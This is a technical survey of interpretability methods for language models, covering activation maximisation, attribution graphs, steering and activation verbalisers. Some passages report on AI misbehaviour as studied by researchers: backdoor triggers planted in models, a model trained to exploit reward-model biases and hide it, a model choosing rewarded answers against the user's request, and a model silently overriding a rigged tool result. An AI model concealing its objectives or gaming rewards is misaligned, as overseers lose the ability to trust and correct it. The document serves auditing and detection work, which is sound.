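$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_i -\ln p(t_{i+1} \mid t_1, \dots, t_i).$$

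Here $f(t)$ is the unit's activation and $p$ is the probability a language model gives each token, given the preceding tokens. The average of $-\ln p$ is the text's cross-entropy, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Twelve-token passages from the Pile have an average cross-entropy of 3.7, or a probability of about 1 in 40 per token. The paper treats texts with a cross-entropy below 6, or about 1 in 400 per token, as reasonably close to ordinary language.

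The choice of $\lambda$ can decide which text wins. The table compares two texts that EPO found for the same neuron.

| End of the text | Activation | Cross-entropy | Score at λ = 0.1 | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "specific frequency, so for example" | 7.34 | 3.48 | 6.99 | 3.86 |
| "Thedate\*KKril%). example," | 10.16 | 8.16 | 9.34 | 2.00 |

The gibberish scores higher than the readable text only when the weight is below about 0.6. The best weight varies from unit to unit and isn't known in advance, so EPO uses eight weights at once, from 0.1 to 10, and keeps one text for each. At every step, EPO makes 32 variants of each text, replacing one token per variant with a token from a shortlist of the 512 best-ranked at that position. From these 256 variants, it picks the best one for each weight. It can pick the same variant for several weights, and results were substantially worse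 when the researchers ruled this out.

The search often gets stuck at a text that no single swap improves. Every 30 steps, EPO therefore picks a weight at random and keeps only the best text for it. The results get worse at first, but within ten steps they are typically better than before. A full search of 300 steps tests about 77,000 texts and takes about 200 seconds on one graphics processor. At the end, the user can choose from a series of texts, ranging from readable ones that excite the unit moderately to gibberish that excites it strongly.

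Changing one token at a time can fail even with restarts. If an important word consists of two tokens, replacing only one of them can make the text less fluent without raising the activation, although replacing both would help. Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, found an example when they searched for triggers they had planted in models. EPO recovered one-token triggers in 5.1 percent of cases and never recovered triggers of two or three tokens.

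### The "example" neuron

The most detailed demonstration of EPO concerns one feed-forward neuron in Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters. The researchers ran the search 60 times, starting from a different random text each time. Many of the resulting texts contained phrases that introduce an example, such as "for example", "i.e.", "eg" and "so if". One contained "ejemplo", the Spanish word for "example".

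The search also found inputs that a person reading top examples would probably never see. The neuron responds to misspellings such as "Exsample", "exmaple" and "For exampl,", and to odd combinations such as "ie example, if" and "example f.ie.". The researchers compared these results with the 64 most exciting passages in 500 million tokens of the Pile. At a cross-entropy of 4, which is ordinary for such short texts, the best texts from the search had activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the best passages. The search reached much higher activations with less fluent text.

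Misspellings like "exmaple" probably occur somewhere in a corpus of that size, but they are unlikely to appear near the top of a ranked list because correct spellings are far more common. The search is useful here because it doesn't depend on how often people write something.

The combinations are harder to interpret. *Fluent dreaming for language models* suggests that the neuron responds to several phrases and is more active when more than one is present. The published texts are consistent with this but don't establish it. The text with "example f.ie." has an activation of 7.43, hardly more than the 7.34 of the readable text that ends in "so for example". Another text with the same ending, but which begins with "Longlowball in percent apart", has an activation of 10.13. The words before a phrase can evidently affect the activation more than an extra phrase does. Testing the suggestion would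 require adding and removing phrases while keeping the rest of the text the same.

The highest activation varied greatly between runs, from 2.4 to 10.2, or from 0 to 8.6 among texts with a cross-entropy below 5. The neuron has a clear theme only at high activations. Nearly all the texts with activations above 5 contained phrases related to examples, while many other texts produced activations below 5. Someone who ran the search only once and reached just 2.4 could easily have concluded that the neuron has nothing to do with examples.

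Other neurons remain unclear even at their highest activations. One in layer 3 responds to words for components, such as "modules" and "subsystem", to list numbers such as "1:" and to the word "depending". EPO found texts that excited it more than any passage in the corpus did, but the researchers couldn't say what it does. They also ran EPO once on each of six other neurons to give an unbiased impression of its results. For a neuron in layer 12, the most exciting reasonably fluent text was "HELSTON but has not escaped entirely un", which seems to reveal little about the neuron.

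Marking the important words helps somewhat in explaining what a neuron responds to. For every token in a found text, the researchers tried 32 replacements and recorded the smallest and largest drops in activation. If even the best replacement causes a large drop, the neuron depends on that exact token. If only some replacements do, several tokens would work in that position. With this test, the researchers found that a neuron in layer 2 depends mainly on the last few tokens, while one in layer 17 depends on earlier words.

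### Stronger than the corpus, for most latents

Neurons with several meanings are hard to explain with any display, so later studies applied the search to SAE latents. Graham and colleagues chose 205 latents from two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The latents differ in whether they are active on a single word or whole passages, how common they are, and whether they respond to one word or many related ones. The published comparisons cover the 102 latents from Gemma.

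The benchmark counts only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. The upper limit excludes the worst gibberish, and the lower limit excludes texts that merely repeat a word. For each latent, the researchers took each method's most exciting text within this range.

- EPO beat the latent's top examples from a corpus on 95 percent of latents.
- It beat GCG, which has no penalty for unnatural text, on 92 percent.
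- It beat the language model GPT-4o on 97 percent. GPT-4o had seen the top examples and a description of the latent, and wrote its own texts.

Two extensions of EPO did slightly better than the original. In one, GPT-4o rewrites the current texts every 50 steps. In the other, a second model keeps the tokens on which the latent is most active and fills in most of the rest with natural words. The first beat plain EPO on 57 percent of latents, and the second on 60 percent. Both can change many tokens at once, which helps the search move on from texts that no single-token swap would improve. The advantage was greatest for latents that respond to many different words.

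EPO's texts produced activations that averaged about three times the highest recorded for the same latent in the corpus. This figure is rough, because one corpus example scored 35 times the recorded maximum, so some of the recorded maxima must be wrong. These errors don't affect the win percentages, which compare two texts for the same latent.

For some latents, the texts gave a more accurate picture than the top examples. One latent seemed to respond to recent celebrities, but EPO and its extensions excited it more strongly with famous people from the past. Another was mostly active on the number "1" but had a misleading description on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE latents with automatically written descriptions. GPT-4o followed that description and wrote texts that excited the latent only weakly, while the searches found texts that excited it strongly.

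The "1" latent is good evidence that a search can reveal a wrong description, because anyone can check the result by running the model on ordinary sentences with and without the number. Graham and colleagues don't report how often this happens. GPT-4o's poor results suggest that descriptions and top examples often leave out what excites a latent most, but a description can be right about ordinary text and still not help much in writing text that excites the latent very strongly.

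### Better starting points

Cardoso and colleagues designed their method, ADAPT, to address the weaknesses they had found in GCG. Because the results depend heavily on the starting text, ADAPT first builds several texts from single tokens. It repeatedly adds words that are likely under the model, at the end or in the middle, and keeps the texts that excite the latent most. Because the gradient misses many good swaps, ADAPT then switches at random between swaps chosen using the gradient and swaps that are likely under the model. It also divides the texts into three groups that don't compete for all the places, so one early success can't displace all the other texts.

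ADAPT was tested on 486 latents from six layers of Gemma 2 2B and compared with GCG, EPO and BEAST. BEAST builds a text from left to right without using gradients, adding likely tokens and keeping the versions that activate the latent most. The table shows, for each pair of methods, how often the first reached a higher activation than the second.

| Pair of methods | Latents on which the first did better |
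|---|---|
| ADAPT and BEAST | 84.0% |
| ADAPT and EPO | 78.6% |
| ADAPT and GCG | 70.4% |
| GCG and EPO | 63.2% |
| GCG and BEAST | 56.4% |
| BEAST and EPO | 50.2% |

GCG did better than BEAST in the early layers, and BEAST did slightly better in the last ones. They also tended to fail on different latents, which helps explain why a method that combines gradients with likely words did well throughout the model.

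ADAPT can also search for a text that excites two latents at once, even if no such text exists in a corpus. For example, one latent in the last layer is active on text about Marvel films and another on text about magnets. ADAPT's text for the pair contains "Stark magnet", after the Marvel character Tony Stark. This text is analogous to the black-and-white mosaic that researchers generated for two image units. The search didn't work for every pair, because two latents that require different tokens can't both be highly active at the same position.

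### Why the two studies rank EPO differently

Two studies compared EPO with GCG on latents from Gemma 2 2B, but their tests differed in several ways. EPO beat GCG on 92 percent of latents in one study and lost to it on 63 percent in the other.

| | Graham and colleagues | Cardoso and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Texts that count | Cross-entropy from 3 to 9 | All |
| Activation | Highest at any token | At the last token |
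| Length of text | 36 tokens | 10 tokens (8 to 15 for EPO) |
| Separate starts for GCG | 3 | 6 |
| Separate starts for EPO | 3 | 1 |
| EPO beats GCG | 92.4% | 36.8% |

The limits on cross-entropy clearly favoured EPO. Graham and colleagues obtained 306 texts from GCG, but only 124 were within the limits, and 22 of the 102 latents had no GCG text that counted. Cardoso and colleagues counted every text and scored it by its raw activation, so producing gibberish did not lower GCG's scores.

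The limits don't explain the whole difference, however. When Graham and colleagues included all texts, EPO's average activation was 3.3 times the recorded maximum, still higher than GCG's 2.2. The number of attempts probably matters as well. Graham and colleagues ran GCG as a version of EPO that keeps one text instead of eight, so it tested far fewer variants per step. Cardoso and colleagues let GCG improve six texts independently and counted the best. Their EPO also kept six texts, but these competed with one another and soon became near-copies of a single text with different degrees of fluency. Because the search depends so much on chance, six independent attempts are more likely to produce a text with a high activation.

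The results also depend on how activation is measured. Graham and colleagues repeated their test using the average activation over the whole text instead of the highest value. GCG then beat EPO on 68 percent of latents, even within the limits on cross-entropy, and EPO's success against the top examples fell from 95 to 67 percent. EPO is therefore better than GCG at finding a reasonably fluent text with one very exciting token, but neither study shows that it is better in general.

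### Does fluency make a text easier to understand?

The choice of measure reflects a disagreement about whether a text should be fluent. Graham and colleagues argue that fluent texts are more likely to occur in real use and reveal more about how the model works. Cardoso and colleagues object that the goal is to find what excites a latent, and that a penalty for unnatural text may only hinder the search.

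In a test by Graham and colleagues, five people rated 80 texts, and their ratings agreed closely with cross-entropy (a correlation of 0.94). This shows that cross-entropy is a good measure of how natural a text seems, at least for the short stories in that test, but not that natural texts explain a unit better. The upper limit of 9 is also lenient, because it corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 8,000 per token. The text that ends in "Thedate\*KKril%). example," has a cross-entropy of 8.16 in Pythia-12B, so it would count as fluent enough.

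To test the benefits directly, Cardoso and colleagues added the same kind of penalty to GCG with four different weights and ran it on the 50 mostly difficult latents. Larger weights led to lower activations, so the penalty didn't help the search avoid dead ends. Three people, one of whom co-wrote the study, then rated texts for these latents and ten easier ones. For each latent, they saw an explanation, the latent's top examples and, in random order, three texts from GCG, GCG with a moderate penalty and ADAPT. They gave a text 1 if they saw no pattern in it and 5 if the pattern was obvious and matched the top examples.

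The penalty didn't clearly change the ratings, but ADAPT's texts scored significantly higher than the others. For plain GCG, texts with higher activations also got higher ratings (a correlation of 0.65). Nearly all texts that excited a latent more than its best corpus example showed an interpretable pattern, even when they were gibberish. So for SAE latents, a stronger activation usually means a clearer text, unlike in some of the studies of generated images.

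These results are good evidence against a simple penalty, but fluency may still be useful. ADAPT starts from texts made of likely words, draws about half of its later changes from the model's predictions, and adds a penalty towards the end. Its success suggests that ordinary language can be a useful source of starting texts and new words, even if penalising unusual text from the beginning does harm.

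The ratings also measure only whether a text fitted the explanation, because the raters already knew what each latent was supposed to detect. They didn't have to work out the explanation from the text or predict the latent's activation on a new sentence. Only texts that matched the top examples could get the highest mark, so a text that corrected misleading examples, as with the "1" latent, would have got at most 4.

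### What a text beyond the corpus says about ordinary use

A single run of the model can confirm that a found text excites a unit more than anything in a corpus, so the text is evidence of what the unit can respond to. It can show that a unit's name, such as "recent celebrities", is too narrow, or reveal a response to something rare in ordinary writing, such as "exmaple". It can't show how often the unit responds in this way, or what the unit does at the moderate activations that make up most of its use.

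The search's advantage over a corpus also depends on how strange the texts are allowed to be. *Fluent dreaming for language models* tested this with 50 random directions in each of seven layers of Pythia-12B. With no limit on cross-entropy, EPO found texts that matched the directions better than anything in 100 million tokens of the Pile. Among texts with a cross-entropy below 6, the corpus did slightly better, so the extra activation for these directions came from text that people don't write.

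Models may also process such text in an unusual way. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025) used GCG to find strange texts that lead a model to nearly the same continuations as an ordinary text. For a small model trained on children's stories, the strange text matching "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." begins with "Bee Squeak Dickie paw". Such texts contain many tokens that are rare in the training data. In 17 openly available models, a simple classifier could usually tell them from ordinary texts using only a few numbers from the model's internal state, even though the outputs were similar.

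This resembles the finding that synthetic images reach a class unit through unusual processing, but the evidence is weaker. Melamed and colleagues set the most distinctive numbers to zero and found that, in most layers, this disturbed the strange texts about as much as the ordinary ones. So the internal states differ, but the strange texts don't seem to depend more on those numbers. They also searched for texts with a certain effect on the output rather than texts that excite a unit, and they didn't penalize unnatural text.

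In the children's-story example, deleting the final full stop changed the model's continuations about six times as much as deleting "Bee", the next most important token. Most of the other words had little effect, so a person who tries to find a meaning in all of them will probably see patterns that have nothing to do with the model's behaviour. Ordinary texts also depend heavily on a few tokens, but their other words at least belong to a sentence.

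Even fluent texts can give too narrow a picture of a unit. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) replaces the separate search for each unit with a language model trained to write exciting texts. This model receives a direction in the internal state of another model, Qwen3.6-27B, and writes a text. Its training reward increases as Qwen's internal state on that text points more closely in the given direction. A search with GCG took 82 times as much computing time as writing 64 texts with the trained model, and a search with EPO took 280 times as much. When the task was to reproduce the internal state from a given passage, an independent language model assigned the texts slightly higher probability than the original passages.

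The researchers had the trained model write eight texts for each of 512 SAE latents. For 89 percent of the latents, at least one text activated the latent, and for 31 percent, at least one activated it more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 million tokens. Failures were common for latents that respond to lists and tables (29 percent) but almost absent for latents that respond to topics (0.1 percent). Eight short texts about the right subject may still lack the layout that activates a list or table latent.

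A language model then wrote descriptions from these texts, and the researchers scored them on new passages from the corpus. The descriptions recognised only 38 percent of the passages that activated the latent, compared with 71 percent for descriptions based on corpus examples. They were better at rejecting passages that didn't activate it. The generated texts do excite the latent, but they are too similar to show the range of things that excite it in ordinary writing. The training rewards only the single best text. Choosing the most varied texts instead of the most exciting ones still gave worse results than using corpus examples. The training itself may need to reward variety, as image researchers did when they generated several different pictures for one unit.

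## From what excites a unit to what the model does

A unit affects the model's answer only through its outgoing weights, and a list of the texts that excite it doesn't include those weights. A researcher could therefore know every such text and still be wrong about what the unit does.

Later layers may not use the unit's output on a particular text. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *circuit-tracer*, which describes a program for studying language models, that not every latent active on a text affects the answer. Another unit may do the same job, so the model would give the same answer without this one. Or the unit may promote words that have little to do with what excites it. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* describes a unit that is active on sentences about business and competition and makes words about war more likely. It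 seems to help produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which is hard to guess from only the sentences that excite it or only the words it promotes.

A latent's effect can even be the opposite of what the texts that excite it suggest. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, often found latents in the late layers of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that are active just before a certain word and make that word less likely. One of them is active where "Austin" is the likely next word, so a person looking at its top examples would probably conclude that it helps the model say "Austin". The researchers suspect that such latents regulate the model's confidence, but they aren't certain.

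They also describe a rough progression through the model. Latents near the input detect tokens and other simple properties of the text, those in between are more abstract, and those near the output are easiest to understand by the tokens they promote or suppress. A latent that detects "Dallas" is easy to name from its top examples because the same word is marked in each. A latent that promotes "Austin" as the next word may be active on "is", "in" or "near", depending on which word comes before "Austin", so the marked words look unrelated. The GPT-2 neuron that promotes "an" was confusing for the same reason.

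### Switching units off and turning them up

*Ablation* means replacing a unit's activation with a value that doesn't depend on the text and measuring how the output changes. Zero is the simplest choice, but it can put the model in a state that never occurs in practice. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) mainly uses the unit's average activation over many texts.

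They test whole groups of units, called *circuits*. Suppose that $m(S)$ is the model's preference for the correct next word when only the units in $S$ work normally and all the others are fixed at their averages. After "The parents", for example, the preference is the score for "are" minus the score for "is". A circuit $C$ then gets two marks:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{all}) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\text{all but } C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{all}) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

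Faithfulness should be 1, because the circuit should be enough to produce the behavior by itself. Completeness, despite its name, should be 0, because none of the behavior should remain once the circuit is removed.

An invented example shows why both marks are necessary. Units A and B have the same effect, and either one alone is enough to give the model a preference of 4 for "are". With neither unit, the preference is 0.

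| Circuit | Preference with only the circuit | Preference without it | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A researcher who switched off A and then, separately, B would see no change and conclude that neither matters.

In Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues found that about 200 feed-forward neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on subject-verb agreement. The test sentences included harder cases, such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the nearest noun is plural but the subject is singular. With the best attribution method, circuits of neurons were about as small as circuits of SAE latents. This weakens the case that SAEs are necessary, at least for choosing between two forms of a verb.

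A researcher can also set a unit's activation to a high value while the model generates text and see what changes, which is called *steering*. This shows what the unit can promote, but the strength is hard to choose, because a small increase may do nothing and a large one can ruin the text. A very high activation may also be as unrepresentative of ordinary use as the extremes that activation maximisation reaches.

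Interventions were particularly useful on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Its training text described these biases in a fictional study. Lindsey and colleagues found a latent that, in ordinary text, was active almost only in passages about that study or the biases. The latent also responded to text laid out as a conversation between a person and an assistant. It was active in all 100 short questions and statements they tested in that layout, but in only one of them without it. Ordinary text alone would have suggested that it was a latent for the study.

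One of the biases favours poems that are followed by a rhyme about the poem itself. Inhibiting this latent and several related ones reduced the probability that the model would start such a rhyme from about 48 to about 12 percent. The passages about the study had revealed the right subject but not when the latent affected the model's output.

The model had also learned to recommend chocolate in recipes. Asked for the best ingredient for a soup, it answered "Chocolate". Most of the support for this answer came from latents for ordinary cooking topics, such as herbs, and only a little came from the bias latents. Yet strongly inhibiting the bias latents changed the answer to "vegetables". A changed answer therefore shows that a unit made the difference between two answers, but not that it contributed most of the support for the original one.

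### Descriptions based on the output

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability* proposes two ways to describe a unit by its effects. *VocabProj* takes the direction $d$ that the unit adds to the model's running list of numbers and calculates

$$w = U\,\mathrm{norm}(d),$$

where $\mathrm{norm}$ is the model's final rescaling step and $U$ is the matrix that turns the final list into a score for every token. A language model then writes a description from the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest. This requires no text at all, but it leaves out whatever later layers do with the direction. That may be why it works worse for units in early layers. *TokenChange* does include the later layers. It runs the model on 32 random passages with the unit set to a high value and records which tokens' scores change most on average.

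The study used two tests to compare these descriptions with the usual ones from top examples, on about 9,600 SAE latents and 2,560 neurons in four language models.

- For the input test, a language model reads the description and writes five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not. The description passes if the first five produce a higher average activation.
- For the output test, the researchers amplify the unit while the model writes 12 short texts, and do the same with two randomly chosen units. Another language model sees the description and has to pick the matching set of texts. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

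Descriptions from top examples usually did better on the input test. For neurons in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, they passed 85.6 percent of the time, compared with 71.2 percent for VocabProj and 74 percent for TokenChange. The order was reversed on the output test. For latents in Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, descriptions from top examples passed 49.2 percent of the time, compared with 56.5 percent for VocabProj and 54.9 percent for TokenChange. The gap between descriptions from top examples and those from the other two methods sometimes reached 15 to 30 points.

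The output test somewhat favours output-based descriptions, because amplifying a unit that promotes certain tokens tends to fill the texts with those tokens. But this can't explain why combining the two sources also improved the *input* results. For the same Gemma latents, giving the describing model both the top examples and a list of promoted tokens raised the pass rate on the input test from about 57 to 67 percent. Perhaps the tokens clarify which of several themes in the passages is relevant.

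A high score for predicting a unit's activations can't replace a test of the unit's effects on the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability* cites Paulo and colleagues, who found that several input-based scores were negatively correlated with a score based on interventions. It also cites Huang and colleagues, who tested GPT-4's descriptions of neurons and found that the neurons had no causal influence on the concepts described.

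The researchers also compared the two descriptions of 100 latents for which both descriptions had passed both tests. The descriptions were similar for 41 latents. For 23, the output-based description was a more general version of the other, and for another 23, the two covered different aspects that made sense together. For example, one latent was active on political events and milestones and promoted words for days, weeks and months. For the remaining 13, the descriptions had no clear connection.

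Output-based descriptions can also help find inputs that activate a latent. In some of the Gemma SAEs, up to 29 percent of the latents are "dead", meaning that nobody has found a text in the corpus that activates them. For each of 1,850 dead latents, the researchers generated 1,600 candidate texts from the promoted and suppressed tokens and from descriptions based on them. They found an activating text for 62 percent of the latents in the running list but only 9 percent of those in the feed-forward layers. In 73 percent of the successful cases, a start marker and one other token were enough. Such texts hardly ever occur in ordinary use, so they prove that a latent can be active but not that the model uses it much.

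Both methods fail to explain some units because no token expresses what those units do. One example is a unit that tracks a word's position in the sentence.

### An attribution graph from "Dallas" to "Austin"

Even a good description of one unit doesn't show how several units together produce an answer. An *attribution graph* is a diagram that shows which units contributed to one answer and how they influenced one another. Lindsey and colleagues introduce the method with the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Austin". The model could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a similar sentence.

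They begin by building a stand-in for the model, using the method from *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues). A transcoder with 30 million latents replaces the feed-forward neurons in all layers. The stand-in copies the original model's attention patterns for this prompt. It also adds "error nodes", which nobody can interpret, to make up the difference between the transcoder's output and the real one.

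Next, the researchers calculate how much each active latent contributed to every later one. Because the attention patterns and rescaling factors are fixed, the input to a latent is a simple sum. For two latents at the same token, one term in that sum is

$$a\,(d \cdot e),$$

where $a$ is the earlier latent's activation, $d$ is the direction it writes to the running list, and $e$ is the direction that the later latent reads. If $a$ is 5 and the match between the directions is 0.6, the earlier latent contributes 3. For latents at different tokens, the fixed attention patterns also enter the calculation. The researchers then remove the latents and links that contribute little to the answer.

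The researchers name each remaining latent by looking at passages in which it is active, the same top examples as before. They combine latents with related meanings into groups such as "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin". All the words in the finished diagram come from this step, so misleading examples would produce a misleading diagram even if every link were correct.

The links show what the model did with each group:

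- "Dallas" activates "Texas", which promotes "say Austin".
- "Capital" activates "say a capital", which also promotes "say Austin".
- "Say Austin" raises the score of the word "Austin".
- "Texas" and "say a capital" also raise that score directly.
- "Dallas" has a direct link to the "Austin" latents that bypasses "Texas".

Top examples could have shown that latents for Texas were active on this prompt, but not that "Dallas" activated them or that they contributed to the answer. The links also show which part of a latent's label is relevant to the prompt. One of the Texas latents is active on text about law and government in Texas, but the legal part of its meaning matters little here.

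The graph describes the stand-in, so the researchers tested the graph on the original model. They inhibited one group of latents at a time by setting each latent to a negative multiple of its normal activation. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model continued with something that wasn't a capital.

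They then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found the latents for California. Back on the Dallas prompt, they inhibited the Texas latents and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with places that are not US states, though some needed a stronger intervention.

The swap is the best evidence for the two-step account, since memorising a sentence about Dallas would not explain the answer "Sacramento". The changes in other latents are weaker evidence, because the intervention holds activations fixed up to a certain layer, and in those layers the effects match the graph automatically. But the researchers chose their labels and groups before measuring any effects, so they couldn't adjust the diagram to fit. Arora and colleagues later reproduced the case with ordinary neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. They found small sets of neurons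 for single steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and changed the answer by steering them. So the result does not depend on the transcoder or on one company's model.

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from these successes, and even they capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Because the stand-in copies the model's attention patterns, the graph can't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another. Hanna and colleagues warn that such graphs often miss latents involved in attention, and can miss important mechanisms when much of the influence comes from error nodes.

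It is also hard to tell why something is missing from a graph. When Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, latents for the rhyme word are sometimes active at the line break before the second line. The researchers found such latents in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned the rhyme, or the transcoder may have had no latent for the planned word.

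### Interpreting units from weights and circuits

A graph explains only one prompt, but Golimblevskaia and colleagues use the same calculations to describe a unit in general. Only the activation $a$ in the term $a\,(d \cdot e)$ depends on the text, so they can calculate the match $d \cdot e$ from the weights without running the model.

Their method, *WeightLens*, starts from this match. It compares the direction that a latent reads with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary and keeps the tokens that stand out sharply, by at least 4 standard deviations in GPT-2. It also finds earlier latents with unusually strong connections to this one and adds the tokens that describe them. A strong connection in the weights may never matter in practice, so WeightLens then runs the candidate tokens through the model and discards any that don't activate the latent. Finally, it merges different forms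 of the same word. The description can also include tokens that the latent promotes, but the method cannot check these.

The procedure needs neither a corpus nor a language model to write the description, so it avoids biased samples and invented themes. For latents that respond to particular tokens, its descriptions matched or beat those from the usual methods. The procedure can't describe a latent that needs context. For example, no token on its own will activate a latent that responds only to things the text has already mentioned.

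*CircuitLens*, the method that shows a describing model only the active token and its strongest contributors, is for latents of this kind. It can also trace a latent's influence forwards by calculating how much the latent added to the score of each token the model went on to generate. The describing model's input can then include both what activated the latent and what the latent did in the same passage.

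The program draws 100 passages from the whole range of activation, not just the top. It divides the range into 20 bands and gives extra weight to bands that contain few passages. To group passages by what caused the activation, it measures the similarity of two passages as the number of contributing latents and attention steps they share, divided by the number that appear in either. If latents A, B and C contributed in one passage and B, C and D in another, the similarity is 2/4, or 0.5.

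Like attribution graphs, CircuitLens treats attention patterns as fixed, so it can show that an earlier word contributed through attention, but not why the model attended to that word.

### Putting an internal state into words

Some recent methods skip units and marked words and instead produce sentences about the model's internal state. The change in priorities at Anthropic helps explain the interest in them. Lindsey writes in the December 2026 update that investigations of unwanted actions often depend on what a model was "thinking" at the time, or on what in its situation led to the decision. The model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to this, because newer models can solve harder problems without writing the steps down. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described a similar move at Google DeepMind, from ambitious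 reverse engineering towards solving practical problems. For someone investigating a single incident, a sentence about one internal state would be more convenient than labels for thousands of latents.

An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal state. Researchers feed that state, a list of numbers, into the oracle along with a question. They train it on questions whose answers they already know from the original text, so its training leaves out the cases of most interest, where nobody knows the answer.

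Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for known answers. They train two copies of the model under study. One, the verbaliser, receives an internal state $h$ and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, sees only those paragraphs and tries to recover the state as $\hat h$. Training minimises the average of

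$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2.$$

The reconstructor should succeed only if the paragraphs contain information about the state, but the objective doesn't require them to be true or even readable. To get readable text, the researchers first train both copies on summaries written by another model, then penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far. On a scale where 0 means always guessing the average state and 1 means perfect recovery, the score is 0.3 to 0.4 after this initial training and 0.6 to 0.8 after the full training.

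The researchers edited the sentences to test whether they reflect something the model uses. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". At the line break, the verbaliser's text mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", converted both versions back into internal states, and added the difference between them to the model's state. When the added difference was strong enough, the second line ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Some of the lines were clumsy, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

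Another experiment rules out the explanation that this edit simply made the word "mouse" more likely. The instructions revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. The model nearly always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbaliser's text and applied the difference at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than after a random push of the same kind. The edited words don't name any answer, so the text seems to have captured something about the situation that influenced the choice.

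The verbaliser's sentences have also led to discoveries that other evidence confirmed. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian or another language to a prompt in English. Long before the reply began, the verbaliser's text referred to the foreign language, as if the user's native language were Russian. The researchers suspected a fault in the training data and found prompts that had been translated into English while their replies were still in the original language.

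Individual statements are much less reliable. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser's output included the name of a specific chronicle that the passage didn't mention. False claims about the text were common and didn't become rarer as the reconstruction improved. Claims were more often true if they were about the general theme rather than names or quotations, and if they reappeared at neighbouring tokens rather than appearing only once. Removing a true claim tended to harm the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims.

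The two copies might also develop a private code, so that the paragraphs carry information beyond their ordinary meaning. There is little sign of this, because paraphrasing the paragraphs or translating them into French reduced the recovery score only slightly. But all the checks for false claims concern the text that the model had read, and nobody can check a claim about what the model suspects or intends in the same way.

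In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (September 2026), Zhao, He and colleagues measured how much such methods recover. They took internal states of Llama 3.1 8B at the end of texts of up to 64 tokens, including news, scientific writing and requests to chatbots. They asked one question about the gist of each text and one about a detail, and a language model marked the answers from 0 to 1. For a sentence about an awards ceremony, a method might report only that there was a ceremony, or name the wrong host.

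| Method | Gist | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Best earlier method | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.62 |

In their own method, a trained model first reconstructs the original text from the internal state, without seeing any question. A separate model then answers the questions using only the reconstruction. If an answer is wrong, a reader can check the reconstruction to see which step introduced the error. The training rewards reconstructions that allow correct answers and contain the right names and numbers. On medical summaries, which were not part of the training, the method produced invented patient names far less often than methods trained to answer questions directly.

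The improvement is probably smaller than it appears in the table, because the model that scored the answers also supplied the rewards during training. The reconstructions also became more repetitive after training with rewards. In 28 percent of the outputs, at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats, compared with 0.6 percent before. A low score doesn't prove that a method invents things, since a single internal state may not contain every detail of the text. The comparison didn't include natural language autoencoders, so it is unknown how often they invent things on these texts.

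Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the sentences to generate hypotheses, which they then test in other ways. In one case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to do a calculation with a tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The verbaliser's text suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. An attribution graph supported this. Latents for numbers ending in 91 were already active on the original problem, and they had more influence on the answer than a latent for 92 that was active on the tool's result. The verbaliser's text also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers take this to mean that the model registered the mismatch and had not planned to deceive. Only the verbaliser's text supports that reading, because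 the graph covers only where the number came from.

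## Whether images are easier to explain than text

People usually find it easier to read a display of what excites an image unit than the same kind of display for a text unit. One likely reason is that people recognise a two-dimensional pattern at a glance. If nine photographs in a small grid all contain a lamp, a viewer notices it almost at once. Nine passages take much longer because the viewer has to read them one by one and remember the earlier ones while looking for what they share.

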